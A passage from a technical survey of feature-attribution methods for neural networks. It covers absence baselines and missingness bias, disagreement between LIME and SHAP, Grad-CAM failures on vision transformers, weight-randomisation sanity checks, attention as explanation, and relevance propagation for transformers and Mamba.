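| KernelSHAP | 0.2875 | 0.1875 | 0.475 |

The middle row uses each of the four combinations once, with no penalty on the coefficients and with D² equal to the number of missing inputs. A narrower width would move its scores closer to occlusion's, and a wider one would move them closer to KernelSHAP's, though they need not match KernelSHAP's when there are more than two inputs. All three methods used the same model and the same applicant.

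### The absence-baseline problem

Leaving an input out was easy with the loan tree, because we could average over the other applicants. But most image models need a complete picture, so these methods fill the gap with a stand-in, called the absence baseline, such as grey, black or blurred pixels. A photograph with a black square in it may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the change in output may reflect how the model extrapolates to strange pictures instead of what the hidden patch contributed.

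*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) tested how much this matters. It used ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels in each picture were replaced with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures altered in the same way averaged 63.53% accuracy over five runs, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it. Unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap, because the new networks may have learned to rely on pixels that the original ignored. Retraining has since become a common way to rank explanation methods, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the rankings have a persistent bias related to blurriness.

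In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found that as they blacked out square patches of an image, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted "maze", "crossword puzzle" or "carton". These labels describe the pattern of black squares better than they describe the original subject. The predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first.

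They also ran LIME on the network with eight baseline colours and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed little more than random ones would. The usual removal check deletes the top-ranked patches to see how soon the prediction changes. On this check, random rankings did about as well as LIME's.

The results were better for a vision transformer, which turns each patch of a picture into a token. Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens for missing patches instead of filling the patches with a baseline colour. The network's prediction mostly stayed the same or changed to a related one, and LIME explanations of the network clearly beat random ones on the removal check. The quality of a "model-agnostic" explanation can therefore depend on the model's family. Dropping tokens requires changing how the network processes its input, which someone with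 access only to its predictions cannot do.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use only a model's output scores to reduce missingness bias, the distortion in its predictions caused by blanking out parts of the input. In one example, a brain-scan classifier switched from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant regions and left the tumor visible. They fitted a linear correction to the outputs to make predictions on blanked inputs match those on complete ones. On medical images, text and tables, this reduced the bias about as well as retraining the model, and often better. However, the correction is fitted to reproduce the original prediction even when the blanks have removed the evidence for it, so low bias doesn't establish that the attributions are right.

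XGBoost has built-in support for missing values, but using it increased the bias on two of the three tabular datasets that Sridhar and colleagues tried. Madsen and colleagues proposed training models on incomplete inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a language model trained this way from the start, so that missing information is a familiar input. People can also deliberately manipulate explanations of this kind, for example to hide a model's use of race or gender.

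### Explanations that follow the output

An input can look important just because it varies with the model's output. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, call this explanatory inversion. They trained models on artificial data in which they knew the relevant inputs, then planted a misleading clue in the test data only:

- **Tables:** Two of six inputs determined the answer. At test time, one of the other four became a noisy copy of the answer.
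- **Images:** A network learned to tell circles from squares. At test time, every square came with a bright pixel in the corner.
- **Text:** Sentences were positive if they contained "apple" or "banana". At test time, 95% of the positive ones also contained an irrelevant word such as "peach".

Their inversion score combines two measures. Reliance, R, is the correlation between changes in an input's attribution and changes in the output when they perturb that input. Faithfulness, F, is higher when the inputs with large attributions are those whose removal changes the output most. The score is √[(R² + (1 − F)²)/2]. They report it as a percentage, and lower is better.

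| Data and model | SHAP, before → after the clue | LIME | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables, random forest | 24.0 → 38.2 | 21.8 → 39.9 | not tested |
| Tables, neural network | 25.7 → 42.3 | 26.8 → 43.6 | 26.5 → 42.8 |
| Images, convolutional network | 46.4 → 62.8 | 53.8 → 62.1 | 45.6 → 58.4 |
| Text, small transformer | 60.9 → 70.8 | 58.0 → 58.5 | not tested |

The score rose in every case, but this is weaker evidence of inversion than it looks. For SHAP on the random forest, most of the score's increase came from faithfulness falling from 67.3% to 47.3%, while reliance rose only from 8.7% to 11.4%. The similarity between the attributions and the known importance of the inputs fell less than faithfulness did, from 88.6% to 83.3%.

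The experiment also assumes that the models ignore the planted clue. A network that has never seen a bright corner pixel might well react to one, for the same reason that ResNet-50 reacts to black squares. Occlusion assigns importance to the pixel only if removing it changes the output, so any importance it assigns is evidence that the network responded to the pixel. Tan and colleagues also propose reducing attributions that shift when the input changes slightly but the prediction stays the same. This lowered the scores, but cut the effect of the planted clue by only 1.8 percentage points on average.

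### When methods disagree

Many users run several explanation methods on the same prediction, hoping they will agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several methods, and 21 had often found disagreements. Most cared about which inputs ranked highest, their order and their signs, and hardly any compared the raw values. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures of agreement, such as the share of top inputs that two explanations place at the same rank.

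They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets:

- On COMPAS, which has seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, they explained a neural network's risk predictions. Ten of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants.
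- On news sentences, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words at the same rank.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over large patches. Two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

LIME and KernelSHAP can agree and still both be wrong, because both work by blanking out patches and could share the resulting errors. Finding out which method is wrong requires a model whose correct attributions are known, such as an additive model.

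Another study asked 25 people from universities and companies which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. When KernelSHAP was one of the two, they chose it 66.7% of the time, often because of its theory or because its answer matched their intuition. Fourteen of the participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

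In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reply that the methods disagree because they measure different things. They prove that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, all fit a linear model to the black box, but over different neighbourhoods and with different measures of error. They also prove that no explanation can be best everywhere. For any type of surrogate, there is a smallest achievable worst-case error over all inputs. Every surrogate of that type has at least that much error in some neighbourhood, however well it fits another. The two lines fitted to x³ illustrate the problem. If the black box is linear, one surrogate can fit every neighbourhood, so Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover such a model exactly.

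This accounts for much of the disagreement, and it means users do better to start by asking which changes to the input they care about. A loan applicant may want to know what a small rise in income would do, while an auditor may want a comparison with the average applicant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends that researchers report such choices along with the scores. But some disagreements don't come from different questions. For example, Jain and colleagues ran LIME eight times on the same network and changed only the colour of the missing patches, which users have no reason to ask about.

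## Image heatmaps: from convolutional networks to vision transformers

Someone with access to an image network's internals can compute how sensitive its score is to every pixel with one forward pass and one backward pass, usually in milliseconds, instead of blanking out patches of the image. Researchers developed most heatmap methods of this kind on convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, and some of these methods work much worse on them.

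### Plain gradients

The simplest heatmap is the gradient of the score. If F_c(x) is the network's score for class c on picture x, the map is

$$M(x)=\left|\frac{\partial F_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

so each pixel gets the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Suppose a picture has four pixels, with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, and the score is 3a + max(0, b − c). For one such picture, the pixel values, the gradients and the products of the two are

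$$x=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&0.9\\0.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}\qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad x\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.9\\-0.4&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The score is 1.1. Pixel a has the largest gradient, but it is dark and adds only 0.6 to the score, while b adds 0.9. A gradient map shows what the score is sensitive to, which can differ from what produced it. A common variant called gradient-times-input instead displays the products in the last matrix, which here sum to the score.

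Gradients can also jump. If c brightens to 0.95, the term max(0, b − c) switches off and the gradients of b and c drop to zero. A deep network contains many such switches, and its gradient maps tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the picture, and VarGrad takes their variance. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from an absence baseline, such as a black picture, to the real picture, so the result again depends on the choice of baseline.

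### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer because its maps still keep the picture's layout, while its units respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects. Write Aᵏ for the k-th map and Z for the number of locations in it. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

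$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\qquad\qquad M=\max\Bigl(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)$$

Take a photograph with a cat at the top and a dog at the bottom, and a network whose last layer has two maps, one for pointed ears and one for floppy ears:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The network averages each map, giving 1.25 and 1, and scores "cat" as 2 × 1.25 − 1 × 1 = 1.5. Every location in a map counts for a quarter of the average, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere in the first map and −0.25 everywhere in the second. The weighted sum is

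$$0.5A^1-0.25A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0.5\\-0.25&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

The map's four cells add up to 1.5, the cat score. Removing the negative cells leaves heat only on the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without this last step the map sometimes spread beyond the target class. If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 2, the same calculation puts all the heat in the bottom row.

The result is exact because the network averages its maps before classifying. The gradient is then the same at every location, so averaging it loses no information, and Grad-CAM gives the same picture as a class activation map. When there are more layers between the maps and the output, the gradient can vary by location. If the gradient were 1 and −1 in the top row of the pointed-ears map and 0 below, its average would be zero. Grad-CAM would then leave the map out of the explanation, even though the map added 4 −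 1 = 3 to the score.

In practice, Grad-CAM still worked well on VGG-16, which has such layers. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the hottest region of each picture and counted an error if the box or the predicted class was wrong. Grad-CAM's error rate was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for class activation maps on an altered VGG-16 and 61.1% for plain gradients.

### When a class token replaces the average

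The original vision transformer has a token for each patch of the picture and one extra, the class token, which belongs to no patch. This token gathers information from the others through attention, and the classifier reads nothing else. Leaving out some details, the class token takes in

$$z=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

where vᵢ is a vector computed from patch i and aᵢ is the attention weight on that patch. The weights are positive and sum to one.

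A vision transformer that classifies from its class token doesn't use the patch tokens that come out of its last layer, so their gradient is zero and Grad-CAM has to take its map from an earlier point in the network. The gradient there varies between patches, but Grad-CAM averages it. Suppose two patches both have the value 2 and receive 90% and 10% of the attention. With the attention weights held fixed, they contribute 1.8 and 0.2, but Grad-CAM averages the gradients 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and gives both patches a score of 1. Earlier layers have also mixed the patches, so a token may carry information from elsewhere in the image.

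People have adapted Grad-CAM to transformers in different ways. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) lists versions that use the patch tokens, the attention weights, the output of the attention step or other internal activity. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" on the same transformer may therefore have computed different things.

### A benchmark across eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues tested 13 methods across eight networks, using the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset that includes the exact outline of each object. Eleven of the methods ran on every network: six gradient-based methods, Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, and three methods that alter the picture, including occlusion and LIME. Attention rollout and AttnLRP ran only on the original transformer design. The benchmark measured localisation, faithfulness,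 stability under small changes to the picture, concentration of the heat and computing time.

The benchmark measures localisation in two ways. The pointing score, common in earlier work, is the share of images in which the hottest pixel falls inside a box around the object. The mask score, which Nishankar and colleagues trust more, is the share of the heat that falls within the object's exact outline.

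| Network | How parts of the picture mix | Plain gradient, pointing | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM++, pointing | Grad-CAM, mask | VarGrad, mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention between all patches, with a class token | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention inside shifting windows | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
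| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a shrunken copy of the map | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention in local blocks and across a sparse grid | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
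| *Random map* | | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The ranking of methods on one network only weakly predicted their ranking on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing score on each network and found an average correlation of 0.35 between networks (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 means identical rankings and shuffled rankings average 0. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

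Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ account for much of this. Without them, the published scores give an average correlation of about 0.6, and a correlation of 0.87 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. The other methods keep a fairly similar order across models, so the problem is mostly with the methods that rely on spatial maps. SmoothGrad had the best average rank of all the methods.

Grad-CAM did well on the original vision transformer, even though the class token seemed likely to cause trouble. It failed on networks with linear attention, which takes less compute because it avoids comparing every pair of tokens. On EfficientViT-B2, its pointing score was 0.55, worse than choosing a pixel at random.

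Like Swin-B, this network still ends in a 7-by-7 spatial map. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information so widely that the map becomes nearly flat, so the hottest point can land almost anywhere. Across 20 pictures, the strength of the final map varied about half as much between locations as it did in Swin-B. The wide spread of information can't be the whole reason, since every patch in ViT-B/16 can also draw on every other patch, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model. Flatness is a plausible cause, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes of one linear-attention design.

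A heatmap with a low pointing score may still be correct, because the network may be using the background. But on EfficientViT-B2, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and LIME all scored between 0.90 and 0.92, so Grad-CAM's low score more likely comes from an error in Grad-CAM.

### Why Grad-CAM++ breaks under global attention

Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own weight, so that several separate objects can all show up in the map. The weight at location (i, j) of map k is a ratio of higher derivatives:

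$$\alpha^{k}_{ij}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2F_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2F_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}+\displaystyle\sum_{a,b}A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3F_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}$$

The formula comes from assuming that the score is a weighted sum of averaged maps. Nishankar and colleagues argue that under global attention, the sum in the denominator includes many positive and negative terms and can cancel the other part of the denominator, which is twice the second derivative. If the second derivative is 1 and the sum is −1.9, the weight is 1/0.1 = 10. If the sum is −1.99, the weight is 100, and at −2.01 it is −100. A tiny change in the picture can therefore produce a very different heatmap. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it averages first derivatives and has no denominator that can approach zero.

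The stability results fit this account. The benchmark measures the largest change in the heatmap after slight changes to the image, so lower scores are better. Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. On Swin-B, where attention stays inside small windows, it scored 0.206 and Grad-CAM scored 0.204.

In a second run on 100 pictures, Grad-CAM++ had a median of 2.0 on ViT-B/16 and a worst case of 523, so a few extreme cases account for most of the average. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ gave no usable map for 78 of the 100 pictures. This evidence is indirect because it shows the instability that a vanishing denominator would cause, not the denominator itself. The second run also gave plain Grad-CAM a mean of 0.27 on ViT-B/16, compared with 1.94 in the main results. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this difference to the use of different software and a different layer.

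### How far the benchmark can be trusted

The eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so size could explain some of the differences between designs. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), size alone had a large effect on Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based heatmap method. Its pointing score was 0.87 on ViT-B/16 but 0.49 on ViT-L/16, a larger version of the same transformer. A black-box method scored 0.82 and 0.83 on the same two networks, so the larger network was still using the object, but the gradient-based map no longer showed this reliably.

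The boxes are also easy to hit because they are large and usually central, and a random point lands inside one 61% of the time. Under the exact masks, the perfect scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.60, and none of the six methods scored against them exceeded 0.60 on any network. VarGrad matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. Grad-CAM struggles partly because most of the newer networks end in a 7-by-7 map, where each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, which is too coarse to trace an outline.

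The benchmark is least informative about faithfulness. Faithfulness correlation, the standard score, compares attributions with the changes in output when random sets of pixels are replaced. Every average fell between −0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single pictures typically varied by more than 0.2. The methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57). A second faithfulness score separated them slightly better, but the difference was no longer significant after a correction for testing five measures (p = 0.055). Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets per picture instead of the software's default of 100, so using more sets might give clearer results.

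They still recommend Grad-CAM as a fast default for finding objects with vision transformers, except those with linear attention. It took about 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 1.5 seconds for LIME and 11 seconds for occlusion.

### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap can highlight the object in an image without depending on anything the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a simple test for this. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new heatmaps with the original. If a heatmap hardly changes once all the learned weights are gone, it can't help anyone debug the network.

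The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially. The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every switch on the way back, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by the Grad-CAM map. Both produce crisp, attractive pictures, but the guided backpropagation maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

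With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, a viewer could still make out the bird in one photograph after several blocks of the network had been scrambled, but the signs of the attributions had become random. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply gradients by the pixel values of the image. A black pixel has value zero, so its product with any gradient is zero, and a white digit on a black background keeps its shape however the network is scrambled.

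Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence. An analyst who only looked at such a map could mistake it for a real explanation.

### Objections to the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that most of the test images contained one centred object. Even a random network responds to a digit on an empty background, and the digit is also what a trained network's map should highlight. The two maps can therefore agree even when the method works.

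They built tasks where the correct heatmap for a trained network should differ from the heatmap for a random one. In one task, each picture showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test on these tasks.

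Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticised how sanity checks measure similarity in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The usual similarity score depends on how far two maps vary together, so random dots, which share no pattern, get a nearly perfect result on the check. The same flaw inflates the results of speckled gradient maps.

They also showed that scrambling the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. Residual connections carry earlier activity past the scrambled layers, and strong activations from the lower layers tend to still dominate the output. If one group of activations is ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more under random weights, according to their theorem. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, and a method can score better on the test by being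 less faithful.

Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several kinds of relevance propagation predicted this fall better than plain gradients did, which reverses the order from the randomisation test. Blurring has the same problems as any other baseline meant to represent missing input, so the result doesn't settle which order is right. Binder and colleagues agree that a map should respond to the network's weights, but they would use the randomisation test only to check whether a map responds at all, not to rank the maps that do.

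In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, which removes much of the advantage speckled maps had. A second scrambles the entire network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. In this version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree, so every method passed if the test is treated as pass or fail. No method was best across all four combinations of network and dataset, and in some settings a purely random map still outranked Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

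Researchers still use the test widely, but more cautiously. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls it necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a complementary check while acknowledging the objections from Binder and colleagues. Its results still need careful interpretation. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease classifiers, scrambling only the final classifier left a rank correlation of 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, but the rest of the network was still intact, and SmoothGrad removes the speckle that lowers the score for plain gradients. When the earlier layers were scrambled too, SmoothGrad's correlation fell to between 0.20 and 0.32.

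The result can even depend on how the maps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled an entire vision transformer and compared the Grad-CAM maps from before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.92, which suggests that almost nothing had changed, but this measure is high for any two smooth maps. Their rank correlation was only 0.03.

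## Attention weights and relevance propagation

A transformer computes attention weights whenever it produces an output. These weights look like an explanation because they are proportions spread over the input, and anyone with access to the model can display them over a sentence or image without a backward pass. Relevance propagation takes more work because each kind of layer needs its own backward rule.

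### Attention and rollout

In an attention layer, each token produces three vectors, called its query, key and value. The layer compares token j's query with every token's key. A function called the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one, and token j receives the weighted sum of the values:

$$a_{ji}=\frac{\exp(q_j\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m\exp(q_j\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}\qquad\qquad o_j=\sum_i a_{ji}v_i$$

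Here d is the length of the key vectors. One layer's weights don't refer directly to the input, because from the second layer on, each token already carries information from others. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by chaining the layers together. It averages each layer's weights into one matrix A, mixes in the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, and multiplies:

$$R_L=\tfrac12(A_L+I)\,R_{L-1}\qquad R_0=I$$

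Suppose a text has two tokens, and the first draws only on itself. In layer 1, the second token puts 60% of its attention on the first and 40% on itself, which becomes 30% and 70% after mixing in the residual connection. In layer 2, it puts 80% on the first and 20% on itself, which becomes 40% and 60%. For the second token, rollout therefore gives the first token a weight of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, or 58%, and the second token the remaining 42%.

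Rollout ignores the values, the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, and the output being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it produces the same map whether the output is "cat" or "dog". *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier evidence that transformers can work surprisingly well with attention patterns that don't depend on the input. This suggests that the parts rollout leaves out contribute much to the prediction. In the image benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, rollout gave stable maps that located objects poorly, and it was undefined on six of the seven vision transformers.

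### Do attention weights explain a prediction?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that attention weights mostly don't explain a model's predictions. They worked mainly with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The LSTMs read a text in both directions, and an attention layer then weighted the resulting states. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explained the predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

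The agreement was weak, with an average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients of 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. Jain and Wallace also shuffled each text's weights 100 times and often saw little change in the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", but the prediction was essentially the same. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the weights did change its output, probably because a few words were decisive.

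Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the artificial weights, which no trained model had produced. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text and inserted them into a network whose other parts had learned to work with the original weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On one news dataset, fixing every weight at the same value lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so swapping the weights of such a model can't tell us much. They also retrained each model from eight random starting points. For notes on patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs anyway, so finding very different weights was less impressive than it had seemed.

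Next they trained complete models to copy the original predictions while moving attention elsewhere. This worked: on the IMDb film reviews, one such model scored 0.906, about the same as the original, with an average divergence in attention of 0.405 out of a possible 0.69. Finally, they gave the weights from both models to a simple network that scores each word without seeing its neighbours:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
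|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four tasks, so they carry information about which words matter. But a word can be useful for a task even if a particular model didn't rely on it, so this result is better evidence that the weights are informative than that they are faithful. The imitation models don't show whether the weights are faithful either, since two separately trained models may rely on different words. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

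A comparison in Jain and Wallace's paper may be the most useful result for choosing a method. When they replaced the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, the average correlation between attention weights and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Each weight then applied to a single word, whereas in an LSTM, as in the later layers of a transformer, each weight applies to a representation that already combines information from several words.

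Later tests on transformers also found that attention alone is not enough. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, replaced the tokens of a text in order of importance, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two output curves. On next-word prediction with the language model Llama 2, rollout scored −3.49, worse than the −0.07 for random importance scores. A version that multiplies the attention weights by gradients scored 9.79, so the weights are informative when combined with a measure of how the output depends on them. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, used tasks where attention correlated well with importance and still found that attention maps failed as explanations for the people in their experiments. Their study measured trust and reliance, so it tests whether the explanations are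 useful more than whether they are faithful to the model.

### Passing the score backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as a quantity to share out. It starts at the output and divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. The total should stay the same at every layer. If unit j computes a weighted sum z_j of its inputs x_i with weights w_ij, the basic rule is

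$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon}\,R_j$$

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, and the unit has a relevance of 4. The inputs then get 3 and 1. If the unit's relevance were only 2, they would get 1.5 and 0.5. When a non-linear step has one input and one output, all the relevance passes straight through.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two contributions are 3 and −2.9, their sum is 0.1, and the rule splits a relevance of 4 into 120 and −116. A common variant, the γ-rule, reduces this instability by increasing positive weights. With positive inputs and γ = 1, the contribution of 3 doubles to 6, and the relevances become about 7.7 and −3.7.

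In a purely linear network, the basic rule gives each input the amount by which the output would fall if that input were set to zero. Conservation alone doesn't guarantee this, because splitting the 4 into 2 and 2, or giving all of it to one input, would also conserve the total. Each rule therefore needs some further justification.

### New rules for transformers

The basic rule doesn't cover two operations in transformers, the softmax and the product of two activations, as when an attention weight multiplies a value. CP-LRP, a 2022 version of LRP for transformers, avoids both by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all the relevance through the values. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of CP-LRP also left out the feed-forward blocks.

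AttnLRP, the method from Achtibat and colleagues, has a rule for each operation. A product's relevance is split equally between its factors, which is also their Shapley value with a baseline of zero. For a softmax with input scores s_i and output weights a_i, the rule is

$$R_{s_i}=s_i\Bigl(R_{a_i}-a_i\sum_m R_{a_m}\Bigr)$$

Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 1.10 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and both values are 4. The output is 3 + 1 = 4. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 3 and 1 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. The first score then gets 1.10 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2) = 0, and the second also gets 0. This makes sense because shifting attention between two equal values wouldn't change the output. If the values were 5 and 1, the first score would get about 0.41.

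Some relevance doesn't reach the attention scores. AttnLRP assigns it to a bias term, because a softmax returns non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. Total relevance is conserved only if we count this term, which doesn't belong to any token.

The new rules improved the results on every model that Achtibat and colleagues tested:

| Model and test | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, film reviews (area between curves) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
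| Llama 2, next word (area between curves) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| ViT-B/16, photographs (area between curves) | 2.53 | 6.19 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, top token lies in the correct answer | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, top token lies in the correct answer | 91% | 94% |

Most of the gain on photographs came from the γ-rule, since CP-LRP with that rule scored 6.06. The last two rows compare the explanation with a human-marked answer, so they measure plausibility.

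LRP also scores the units inside a network. Achtibat and colleagues found a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that responded to text about cold, using the prompt "Ice bears live in the". When they switched it off and amplified one associated with sweets, the model continued the prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Such an intervention is stronger evidence than a heatmap that looks right.

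You et al. found a result less favourable to AttnLRP when they compared LRP scores with the effect of removing each token from the input to BERT, an older language model. CP-LRP's scores matched the effects of removal better than AttnLRP's did, mainly because of the middle and later layers, though AttnLRP's rules could help in the earlier ones. Removing one token at a time has its own faults, as in the example of the two smoke detectors, so this doesn't prove that CP-LRP is more faithful, but it does mean that the ranking of the two methods depends on the test.

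### State-space models

*Mamba* (2023) introduced a language model that needs no attention and whose computing time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It belongs to a family called state-space models, which read tokens in order and keep a running summary, the state h:

$$h_t=A_th_{t-1}+B_tx_t\qquad\qquad y_t=C_th_t$$

A controls what the state retains, B controls what the model writes to it, and C controls what the model reads out. In Mamba, all three depend on the input. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) starts from gradient-times-input, which is equivalent to a basic form of LRP, and identifies three places in Mamba where gradient-times-input fails to conserve relevance.

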